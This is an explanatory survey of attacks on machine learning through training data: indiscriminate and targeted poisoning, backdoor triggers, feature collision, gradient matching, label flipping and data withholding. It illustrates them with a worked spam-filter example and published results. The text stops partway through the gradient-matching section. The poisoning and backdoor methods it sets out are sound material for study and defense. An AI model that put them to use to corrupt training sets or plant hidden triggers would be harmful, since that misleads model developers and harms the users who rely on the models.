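# Attacks on machine learning through its data: poisoning, feature obfuscation and the denial of training data

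## What a learning system is and where an attacker can interfere

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a junk email filter, an engineer collects junk and ordinary messages and runs a procedure that finds which properties tend to go with each kind, instead of writing the rules herself. The procedure produces a model, a function that labels new messages as junk or ordinary. Image classifiers, malware scanners and large language models (programs that produce text after training on huge amounts of it) are built in roughly the same way.

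Because the model comes from examples, an outsider can sometimes change its behaviour without touching anyone's code or computers. It may be enough to write some of the emails or post some of the pictures it learns from, or to stop posting them. The field that covers such interference is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for it. The term "attack" implies no moral judgement. A criminal who disguises malware to get it past a scanner is an attacker, and so is an illustrator who alters her own drawings so that an image generator learns nothing useful from them.

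The learner is the training procedure together with whoever runs it. A feature is a property of an input that the model uses to decide, such as a word in an email or a texture in an image.

### From collected data to a working model

Training starts with collecting data. In *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) give the example of a malware scanner, whose developers have to gather a large set of programs, each clearly labelled as malicious or benign. Developers of large language models collect far more data by scraping text from all over the public internet, and nobody reads all of it before training. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to make the best use of the computing power available for training.

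For many tasks each example also needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, a 2006 study of filters for spam and for internet worms (programs that copy themselves between computers), point out that some classifier must therefore exist before the learning begins. For email it is usually the user, who marks messages as spam by hand. For worms it may be monitoring software that detects when incoming traffic hijacks a server, which is accurate but slows the server down a lot, or a crude rule, such as flagging any machine that opens too many connections, which takes little computing power but is often wrong. The learned filter is supposed to improve on all of these, but it learns from their labels, including the wrong ones. An attacker can also sometimes choose an example without choosing its label. Vassilev and colleagues mention platforms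 that collect malware samples, where attackers can submit files but the labels come from antivirus signatures.

Language models need no human labels during pretraining, the first pass over a large general corpus, because they learn to predict the next token and the text already contains the right answer. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers that people wrote, collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Each step uses different data from different contributors, so each gives an attacker different opportunities to interfere.

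In training proper, the learner has a family $F$ of candidate functions and picks the one with the smallest total error on the training set $S$. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write this as

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f\in F}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction $f(x_i)$ is from the label. Apart from the choice of $F$ and $\ell$, all of the learner's information about the world comes from $S$.

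Picking the function that does best on $S$ is sensible only if future inputs will resemble $S$. This assumption, called stationarity, is that the training data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Practitioners usually check the result on a test set of examples held back from training. This check is weaker when there is an attacker, because the held-back examples normally come from the same collection as the training data, and a fault planted in that collection may appear in both. Test accuracy is also an average. As Papernot and colleagues note, a model can score very well and still be badly wrong about inputs that rarely occur in normal use. This matters much more if an attacker can choose the inputs.

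After release, the parameters stay fixed, and the model computes answers for new inputs. Some developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, while others keep them private and let users query the model over the internet, which gives outsiders much less to study.

Most deployed systems are retrained before long, though. Spam changes, so the maker of a spam filter retrains it on recent mail. Industrial plants change as equipment ages, so operators retrain their intrusion detectors on readings from the running plant. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that the real attack later goes unnoticed. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that retraining lets a model adapt to changing conditions but also gives an attacker repeated opportunities to shape it, possibly in steps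 too gradual to notice. Retraining also means that inputs to the current model may become training examples for the next one.

### Three ways to interfere

The formula above is a convenient way to tell the attacks apart.

Data poisoning means inserting or changing training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The learning algorithm still runs correctly, but the poisoned examples change the terms of the sum it optimizes, so the attacker doesn't need to modify the model directly.

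Feature obfuscation means hiding, removing, imitating or drowning out the features that a model relies on. When an attacker does this to an input for a trained model, it is called evasion. The training set is sound and the model $f^{*}$ performs well on the test set, but the attacker has altered the input $x$ that the model receives.

Obfuscation can also happen at the training stage. Newsome and colleagues describe a "red herring" attack on filters that recognise a worm by the byte strings common to all its known copies. The worm's author puts irrelevant strings into the early copies, the learner includes them in its description of the worm, and later copies leave them out. An artist who adds a faint pattern to her pictures before posting them does something similar for a different purpose. Both change training examples, so both are also poisoning the data under the definition just given.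 The categories overlap because poisoning is defined by what the attacker changes and obfuscation by how the attacker changes it.

Training-data denial means withholding, blocking, deleting or selectively removing data so that the learner never trains on it. Every remaining example is genuine and correctly labeled, but the model can still be wrong because the remaining data is no longer representative.

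### One spam filter, attacked three ways

A small spam filter illustrates all three. Suppose it learns from 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. The word "prize" occurs in 40 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones, while "meeting" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones.

The filter uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give the rule as a sum of logarithms, which is the same thing as this product:

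$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}\times\prod_{w\in x}\frac{P(w\mid \text{spam})}{P(w\mid \text{legit})}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the odds before the filter looks at any words. It is fixed at 1 here because the filter treats both kinds of mail as equally likely. The product runs only over words in the message $x$. To estimate $P(w\mid\text{spam})$, the filter adds one to the number of spam messages containing the word and divides by the total number of spam messages plus two. This add-one smoothing keeps a word from getting a probability of zero just because it has not appeared yet.

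For "prize" the estimates are 41/102 in spam and 3/102 in legitimate mail, so a message containing that word and no other known word has odds of 13.7 to 1 of being spam. For "meeting" the odds are 3 to 41, or 0.07. In this example, the filter junks any message with odds above 1.

Obfuscation is the easiest of the three. The spammer can write "pr1ze", which a human reader still understands. This string appears in neither pile, so both estimates are 1/102 and the odds drop to 1 to 1. The spammer can also leave "prize" alone and add "meeting", which multiplies 13.7 by 0.07 and again gives 1 to 1. Another word with the same effect as "meeting" would lower the odds to 0.07. Such changes have some limit because, as Dalvi and colleagues observe, a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell anything.

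To poison the filter, the attacker sends 100 messages containing "meeting", and the users correctly report them as spam. The training set now holds 200 spam messages, of which 102 contain the word. The estimated probability of "meeting" appearing in spam rises to 103/202, while its probability in legitimate mail stays at 41/102, so the word's score goes from 0.07 to 1.27. A legitimate message about a meeting now goes to the junk folder unless its other words lower the score enough. If the filter took its prior from the training counts, the odds would double to about 2.5, because there is now twice as much spam as legitimate mail. If the added messages don't contain "prize", the attack also weakens that word as evidence of spam, lowering its score from 13.7 to 6.9.

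The attacker could have sent fewer messages, since sixty-four would have been enough to push "meeting" just past even odds. That is still about a quarter of the enlarged training set, which would be hard for a real attacker to supply, but attacks on real filters can need far less. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a real filter, SpamBayes, useless with access to 1% of its training messages.

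Suppose instead that the training set isn't poisoned, but the 40 spam messages containing "prize" never reach it, perhaps because the spammer avoids the addresses from which the filter's maker collects examples. None of the remaining 60 spam messages contains the word, so its estimate in spam falls to 1/62, while its estimate in legitimate mail stays at 3/102. "Prize" now scores 0.55 and passes. It does better than the misspelling did because two legitimate messages still contain it, so the filter treats it as weak evidence that a message is legitimate.

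In this example, denial is fragile in a way that poisoning isn't. If the spammer withholds only 20 of the 40 messages, "prize" still scores 8.7. If the spammer withholds all but one, it scores 1.08 and the filter still junks the message. A few examples can be enough for the learner, at least when the feature is this distinctive and there is so little opposing evidence.

The attacks also differ in timing. A spammer who misspells words needs no access to the training data, but has to misspell them in every message. Poisoning and denial take effect only when the learner next trains, and then affect everyone's mail until it retrains on better data.

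### Origins in spam and worms

Spammers were using some of these tricks before researchers had settled on names for them. Dalvi and colleagues reported in 2004 that naive Bayes filters had worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up incriminating ones with punctuation. They modelled the contest as a game between classifier and adversary. At a spam conference in January of that year, John Graham-Cumming presented an attack he called "Bayes vs. Bayes", in which the spammer trains a second filter on feedback from the first and uses it to find words that get spam through. *Adversarial Learning*, published by Lowd and Meek in 2005, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model perfectly and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a simple model to evade it. Other papers of the period tested "good word" attacks, which pad spam with words typical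 of legitimate mail. Early poisoning attacks targeted worm detection. Systems such as Polygraph produced worm signatures automatically from captured traffic, and in 2006 researchers showed that an attacker could ruin the signatures by getting specially made harmless traffic included among the suspected worms. Better labelling would have stopped that attack, but in the same year Newsome and colleagues showed that even correctly labelled samples could mislead Polygraph. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes in 2008. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to these worm and spam papers, which is fair for working attacks, though the theory is older. They list 1988 work by Kearns and Li among early examples of evasion, but Barreno and colleagues describe it as bounding malicious errors in training data, which would make it an early study of poisoning.

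### Threat models

Whether an attack works depends on who is attacking and with what resources. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they can change, and what they know.

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which act on the training data, from exploratory ones, which leave training alone and probe or exploit the finished model. The second, specificity, ranges from attacks aimed at one chosen input to attacks that seek any error at all. The third is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The "pr1ze" email is an exploratory integrity attack. The hundred "meeting" emails are a causative availability attack because they train the filter to block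 honest mail.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, developed this into a fuller account of the attacker's goals and capabilities. A virus author wants a file to get through a filter, but an unscrupulous merchant may want a filter to block customers on their way to a competitor's shop. Capability depends on whether the attacker can write training examples, whether the attacker can also set their labels, and above all what fraction of the data the attacker controls. Kearns and Li showed that if a learner must keep its error rate to at most $\varepsilon$, an attacker with arbitrary control over a share of at least $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples can in general prevent it from succeeding. For a target of 1% errors, that share is just under 1%. This is a worst case. Real attackers face more restrictions, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues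 discuss how these depend on the application in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (an expanded version of a 2010 talk, not the NIST report of the same title).

Barreno and colleagues counted knowledge among the attacker's capabilities, while Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and look at the answers. Gray-box attacks cover the cases in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers make them to find out how much damage an attack could do. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which concerns a standard type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. The paper concedes that knowing the training data is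 generally unrealistic, but suggests that an attacker could instead draw a surrogate set from the same distribution. Results obtained under such assumptions are upper estimates of the danger rather than forecasts of what a spammer will achieve.

The list of goals has grown. Papernot and colleagues added confidentiality, since an attacker may want to steal the model or expose the records it was trained on. Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy, and for generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker wants to get around the developer's restrictions on the model's output. For models that classify or predict, they list six capabilities: control over the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment and the source code; the ability to send queries; and "label limit", which is really a restriction, since it means the attacker can't choose the labels.

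Training-data denial fits awkwardly into this scheme. The body of NIST's report describes training data control as taking over part of the training data "by inserting or modifying training samples", which doesn't cover leaving samples out. In the glossary's broader definition, the attacker "controls some or all of the training data", which could plausibly include someone who decides what the learner receives. But the report's index of attacks has no entry for withholding data. The glossary does mention removing data, under "machine unlearning", a technique for removing the influence of particular records from a trained model, for instance at a user's request. It presents this as something a developer does for people, rather than as an action against the developer.

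The older framework, from the 2010 paper, left slightly more room for withholding data. In its game the attacker can alter or select data, and selection describes the 40 missing "prize" messages well, though none of the paper's four spam scenarios involves holding messages back. Research on withholding has mostly come from a different literature, about users, artists and website owners who would rather a company did not have their data. Their position is unusual for a threat model, because each of them may have complete control over their own contribution but none over anyone else's.

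## Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy

Availability poisoning, which many papers call indiscriminate poisoning, makes a model less accurate overall instead of causing one chosen mistake. The hundred "meeting" emails were a small example. The damage depends on the attacker's share of the training data, the training procedure and the task. Published results range from almost no damage to a useless model.

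### The error that no learner can rule out

Kearns and Li derive the threshold of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ with a short argument in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They assume an adversary who knows the correct rule, the distribution of the genuine data and the state of the learning algorithm. They then construct two situations that produce the same training data but require different models.

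An email version of the construction needs four types of message. Ordinary spam is known to be spam and ordinary letters are known to be legitimate, but the correct labels for lottery notices and charity appeals are in doubt. Under rule A, lottery notices are spam and charity appeals are legitimate. Rule B reverses those two labels. The attacker controls 5% of the messages, so 1,000 messages labelled as spam contain 950 genuine examples and 50 planted ones.

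Under either rule, the spam pile starts with 900 ordinary spam messages. If rule A is correct, it also has 50 lottery notices, and the attacker adds 50 charity appeals. If rule B is correct, it also has 50 charity appeals, and the attacker adds 50 lottery notices. Either way, the pile ends up with 900 ordinary spam messages, 50 lottery notices and 50 charity appeals. The attacker does the same to the pile of legitimate mail, so the learner receives identical data whichever rule is correct.

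All it can do is guess. If it guesses wrong, it misfiles 50 of every 950 genuine spam messages, or 5.3%, and the same share of legitimate mail. Treating both doubtful types as spam doesn't help, because under either rule it would junk 5.3% of the legitimate mail. More data doesn't help either, since the proportions stay the same. In general, an attacker with a share $b$ of the examples can prevent any learner from ruling out an error of

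$$\frac{b}{1-b},$$

which is simply the ratio of planted examples to genuine ones.

The argument holds only if the attacker can plant examples in both piles and the genuine data contains enough doubtful cases. A spammer whose messages are always labelled as spam can't plant any in the legitimate pile, which would then reveal which rule is true. If the classes lie far apart, an attacker with 5% of the data may cause much less than 5.3% error. The bound therefore limits the accuracy a learner can guarantee across all possible tasks, but does not predict the result on any particular one.

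Many efficient algorithms can learn to any desired accuracy when chance alone flips each label with some probability below one half, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts. They can't when an adversary corrupts the data, including in the "nasty" noise model, where the adversary can also remove genuine examples. Even when the noise rate is below the threshold, learning takes many examples if the gap is small. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner whose noise rate lies $\Delta$ below the threshold needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ measures the richness of the family of rules, so halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term.

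### Why real training procedures can do worse

Kearns and Li also show that a learner can limit the damage when the family of candidate rules is finite. The learner collects a large sample and searches for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. With high probability, this rule has an error below $\varepsilon$ as long as the attacker controls less than $\varepsilon/4$ of the data. An attacker with 5% of the data could then cause an error of at most about 20%.

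The search may take impossibly long. For monomials, which are rules that require every condition on a list to hold, Kearns and Li proved that if an efficient learner restricted to such rules came close to the best possible tolerance, it would improve on the known approximations for set cover, a standard hard problem. A learner that sees only one kind of example tolerates much less poisoning. With 100 possible conditions and a target error of 1%, a monomial learner that uses only positive examples can tolerate an attacker who controls at most about 0.01% of the data.

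Practical learners avoid the search by minimizing a smooth loss. Such a loss weighs mistakes by their size instead of counting them, so a single extreme example can outweigh many ordinary ones. The average is a simple case, because it is the number with the smallest total squared distance to a set of values. If 99 genuine values equal 0.5 and an attacker adds the value 1,000, the attacker controls only 1% of the data but moves the average to about 10.5, far from any genuine value.

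Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved the general version for least-squares regression, which fits a line or plane by minimizing squared errors. If nothing limits the values of the planted examples, an attacker who controls any positive share of the data can produce any line or plane they choose.

Limiting the values helps a lot in the toy case. If the learner rejects everything outside the range from 0 to 1, the same attacker can raise the average only to 0.505. With many features, though, an attacker who chooses the points well can do considerable harm while staying inside the permitted range.

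### Choosing the poison by optimization

Finding the best poison means solving two problems, one inside the other. Let $S$ be the clean training set, $P$ the poison, $V$ a set of clean validation examples that the attacker has collected, and $w$ the parameters of the model. The attacker wants

$$\max_{P}\; L\big(V, w^{*}(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(P)\in\arg\min_{w} L\big(S\cup P,\,w\big).$$

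The inner problem is ordinary training on the mixed data. In the outer problem, the attacker maximizes the resulting model's loss on clean examples.

An attacker can improve a planted example $x_c$ step by step if they know in which direction to move it. But $x_c$ doesn't appear in the validation loss. It affects that loss only through the trained parameters, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L(V,w^{*})}{\partial x_c}=\left(\frac{\partial w^{*}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w L(V,w^{*}).$$

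The second factor is easy to compute. The first asks how the result of training would change if the planted example moved slightly, and retraining the model for every possible small move would be hopeless. There is a shortcut when the inner problem has a single well-behaved minimum. At that minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must still be zero after $x_c$ has moved and the model has settled again. Differentiating this condition gives

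$$\frac{\partial w^{*}}{\partial x_c}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\nabla_w L(S\cup P,w^{*}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to $w$. For the average of $n$ numbers the formula yields $1/n$, as it should: raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the average by $1/n$.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied this idea in 2012. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and training penalizes points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Points well clear of the gap don't affect the boundary. The attack copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label and retrains the machine with this example included. It then uses the gradient to move the example a small step in the direction that most increases the validation loss, and repeats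 until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the gradient formula holds only while every training point stays in its group. The three groups are points clear of the gap, points on its edge, and points inside it or on the wrong side.

The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, with 100 training images per run. A single planted image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. With one planted image per 100 genuine ones, $b/(1-b)$ is 1%, so this learner did much worse than the bound required. Each attack began with an ordinary mislabelled digit and then altered the image, which raised the error far above the level produced by label flipping alone. A 7 labelled as a 1, for example, gradually acquired a straighter stem and looked more like a 1.

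These were example runs, and the error varied widely in repeated trials. The tiny training set also helped the attacker. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) later reran this attack with the proportion of poison fixed at 3% and found that it weakened as the training set grew.

Label flipping remains attractive to attackers because it requires no crafted inputs. An attacker can choose which labels to flip instead of picking them at random. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the set of flips that most increases a support vector machine's error.

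### Spam filters and regression

For some learners, the attacker can solve the outer problem by reasoning alone. Nelson and colleagues noticed that in SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack email doesn't affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the spam score of a message that contains it. Each extra word therefore either helps the attacker or makes no difference, so the best attack email contains every possible word. In practice, the attacker sends the victim an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which is called a dictionary attack. The Usenet list works better because it includes slang and common misspellings.

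The researchers assumed that the attacker controls the body of each email but not its headers, that users always label the attack emails as spam, and that an organization retrains the filter periodically, such as every week. They started with 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. After 101 attack emails, the filter put so much legitimate mail in the "spam" and "unsure" categories that the researchers judged it worthless to most users.

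The scoring rule explains why so few emails suffice. Before smoothing, a word's score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages scores 0.09, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. After the 101 dictionary emails are added, it occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and scores 0.83. The score of a very common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. But most words are rare, and 101 emails outnumber all the genuine messages that contain a given rare word.

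The figure of 1% makes the attack look somewhat better than it is, because dictionary emails are enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of them contain six to seven times as many words as the whole original collection. A filter's operator who looked at message length would notice them at once.

An attacker has more freedom against a regression model, which predicts a number such as a price or a dose, because the false answer can be any value in the permitted range instead of one of a few labels. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) extended the gradient method to adjust this answer together with the features. They scaled all values to between 0 and 1 and kept the poison inside that range. The method pushes each planted answer away from the line that the clean data would give, and the most effective points lie near the corners of the allowed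 range.

That observation led to an attack that needs much less computation. The attacker draws points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds their features to the corners, and sets each answer to 0 or 1, whichever increases the loss more. The attack needs only rough statistics about the data and some queries to the model, and it does slightly less damage than the full optimization.

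On data from health care, lending and house sales, the optimized attack produced mean squared errors up to 155.7 times those of the unpoisoned model. Because this measure squares each error, the largest increase corresponds to a typical error about 12 times as large. In a case study on warfarin, a blood thinner, the attack changed the recommended dose for three quarters of the patients by an average of 93%. For a tenth of those patients, the change was 359%. A real attacker would need a way to insert false patient records. Jagielski and colleagues mention personalized medicine that learns from patients' own devices, where an attacker who controlled a few devices could submit false records.

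### Neural networks

Early poisoning attacks on neural networks did little to lower their accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls one of the best known, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, ineffective because it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The shortcut through the trained solution no longer works cleanly, because a network's training loss has many minima and $H$ is far too large to invert directly. Several older methods also craft their poison one example at a time, and one of them took 2,153 hours to attack a small image network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

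In 2022, Lu and colleagues replaced the matrix inversion with a faster approximation and trained a second network to produce all the poisoned images together. The following year, Lu and colleagues presented gradient cancelling, an attack in which the attacker first picks a bad set of parameters and then looks for poison that would make training stop there. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the gradients of the planted examples have to cancel those of the clean ones.

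The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the attacker plants 3 examples for every 100 genuine ones. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs. In the last column, the attacker keeps the poison within the range of the clean data.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy (%) | Label flipping | 2022 attack | Gradient cancelling | Gradient cancelling, in range |
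|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 | 11.28 |
| Small network, MNIST | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65 | – | 4.42 | 13.22 | – |

Label flipping lowers the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, by a point and a half and barely affects the neural networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were genuine ones, the two MNIST networks lost 0.1 points or less.

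The 2023 paper also gives a lower bound on the amount of poison needed to produce a given bad model with logistic regression. A bad model is confidently wrong about much of the clean data, so training on that data tends to shrink its weights. To hold the weights in place, the attacker needs examples that the bad model classifies correctly, each of which can push back with a force of at most about 0.28. If the average clean example pulls with a force $G$, the attacker needs at least $G/0.28$ planted examples for each clean one. Least-squares regression has no such cap, so any amount of poison is enough.

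For the bad models in these experiments, the formula gave thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 planted examples per genuine one, which few attackers could supply. These figures come from the two-class version of the formula, which fitted the results best. The limit proved for ten classes is about four times lower. Each threshold applies to one particular bad model, and an attacker can do plenty of harm without reaching it. The convolutional network on MNIST had a threshold of 0.98, yet it lost 9.55 points of accuracy at a ratio of 0.03 and 20.10 at 0.1. Reaching the target model would have meant a loss of 24.78 points.

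A plausible reason that networks hold up better than linear models is that they are more flexible. A linear model has a single flat boundary, and tilting it to fit a few planted points changes its predictions everywhere. A network can often fit an odd example by bending its boundary locally. It is also harder to make training produce a chosen bad network, because the poison has to cancel the gradients in every layer, not just the last.

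However, the networks' apparent resistance was partly due to weak attacks. Within a year, the convolutional network's loss of accuracy rose from 1.11 to 9.55 points with the same amount of poison, and the in-range version of the attack still caused a loss of 5.87 points. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model either. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, the larger ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points and a small convolutional network lost 4.29. Lu and colleagues suspect that the data matter and that MNIST is harder to poison than CIFAR-10. The best evidence that networks resist poisoning better is the comparison on MNIST, where all three models learned from the same images.

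These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the clean training data and the kind of model. A wrong guess about the model can weaken the attack. In the 2022 experiments, poison designed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points, although poison designed against the convolutional network worked on all three models. These models are all small by 2026 standards, and their percentages don't carry over to systems that learn from billions of examples.

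In these experiments, the attacker adds poisoned examples but leaves the original data unchanged. The task is much easier for an attacker who can alter every example, and unlearnable examples rely on this.

### When monitoring notices too late

A ten-point drop in accuracy is easy to spot. An operator who scores each new model on a trusted test set and keeps the old model can reject a bad one before anyone uses it. Availability poisoning is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

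The check requires a baseline. A first model has no predecessor, so its developers may take 89% accuracy for the best the data allow when clean data would have given 95%. Small losses are also ambiguous. A drop of 1.11 points from 99.13% more than doubles the number of errors, but an engineer could easily blame an unlucky training run. In some applications, the true answers also arrive slowly. A lender learns that a model misjudged borrowers only when they default, and a hospital without a trusted test set might learn of wrong doses from their effects on patients.

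Noticing that accuracy has fallen doesn't identify the training examples that caused the drop. An organization that retrains its spam filter weekly can return to last week's version and discard the new mail, but one that has collected data from outsiders for years has to search all of it for the poisoned examples or sanitize the whole set. Some attackers don't mind being discovered. Nelson and colleagues describe a spammer who tries to make the filter so bad that the victim switches it off, which lets all the spam through.

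## Poisoning that plants one chosen error or a hidden trigger

An attacker can plant a particular error without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses in advance one or a few inputs for the model to get wrong, such as an image of a suitcase that the attacker wants a luggage scanner to pass as safe. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, word or object. Both attacks can work with very little poisoned data, and testing the model on held-back data seldom reveals them.

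### Why the test score hardly moves

Let $T$ be the set of inputs the attacker targets, and let $\pi$ be the share of genuine inputs that belong to it. If the poison changes predictions only inside $T$, the model's error on genuine inputs can rise by at most $\pi$. For example, if $T$ contains one image from a test set of 10,000, the error on that set can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. If the trigger never occurs naturally, $\pi$ is zero, and the model can fail on every triggered input with no change in its error on genuine inputs.

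These attacks therefore don't violate the malicious-noise bound, which concerns average error on genuine inputs. For an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data, $b/(1-b)$ is about 0.1%, or ten errors in a test of 10,000 inputs. An attacker who wants one chosen error needs only one of those ten, and a backdoor attack needs no errors on genuine inputs.

The trigger's rarity also explains why the attack needs so little poison. In the toy spam filter, the attacker needed 64 messages to push "meeting" past even odds, because 40 legitimate messages contained the word. Suppose the attacker instead invents the string "xq7" and gets 18 messages containing nothing else into the legitimate pile. The string then scores (1/102)/(19/120), or 0.062. "Prize" now scores 16.1, since the legitimate pile has grown, so a message with both words has odds just under 1 and gets through. No genuine message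 contains "xq7", so none contradicts the poison, and the filter treats genuine mail almost as it did before.

Neural networks are vulnerable to this kind of attack because they can bend a decision boundary around a few odd examples. This flexibility limits the general damage that poison can do, but a targeted attacker only needs to change the boundary locally. Even linear classifiers can be vulnerable at particular points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) measures robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change to get a chosen answer for one test input. For one handwritten 0, changing two training labels from 0 to 4 was enough to make the classifier classify it as a 4.

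### Feature collision

An attacker who controls labels can insert the target into the training data with the wrong label. But often someone else assigns the labels, and a reviewer would correct an obvious mistake. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by changing examples in ways that leave their labels looking right.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a method called feature collision. Say the attacker wants the model to classify a certain picture of a fish, the target $t$, as a dog. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, the base $b$, and looks for a poison image

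$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes for an image $x$ in its second-to-last layer. The first term moves the poison's features towards the fish's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's. The search alternates between a small step towards the fish's features and a small step back towards the dog's pixels. The resulting image still looks like a dog to a human reviewer, who labels it as one.

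The learner then trains on an image labelled "dog" that lies among the fish in feature space. To fit this image, the final layer has to tilt its decision boundary, which also puts the target, right beside the poison, on the dog side.

The attack works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes someone else's trained network, freezes most of it and retrains only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues added one poison image to 1,800 ImageNet pictures of dogs and fish, so that it made up 0.06% of the data, and succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two test images. But the task was unusually favourable to the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attacker also knew $\phi$ exactly.

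A single poison fails when the learner retrains every layer, because the early layers change until the poison's features move back among the dogs while the target's stay among the fish. Shafahi and colleagues made poison and target harder to separate by blending a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 base images. On CIFAR-10, these 50 poisons, 0.1% of the training set, got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. When the attacker wanted an aeroplane classified as a frog, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean model had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

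Not knowing $\phi$ is a serious obstacle for the attacker, because images with similar features in one network may have very different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target in feature space with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, any linear last layer that puts all the poisons on the dog side must put the target on that side too.

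### Gradient matching

Feature collision relies on a network's learned features, which training from scratch will replace. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) targets the training steps instead. If the target image were in the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the parameters towards the wrong answer at every step. The attacker can't insert that image, but can alter other images so that their gradients push in the same direction.

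Let $x_t$ be the target, $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants for it, and $\Delta_i$ the change to the $i$th of $P$ poisoned images, whose label $y_i$ stays correct. Write

$$g_t=\nabla_w \ell\big(f_w(x_t),y_{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_w \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The attack chooses the changes to minimize

$$B(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

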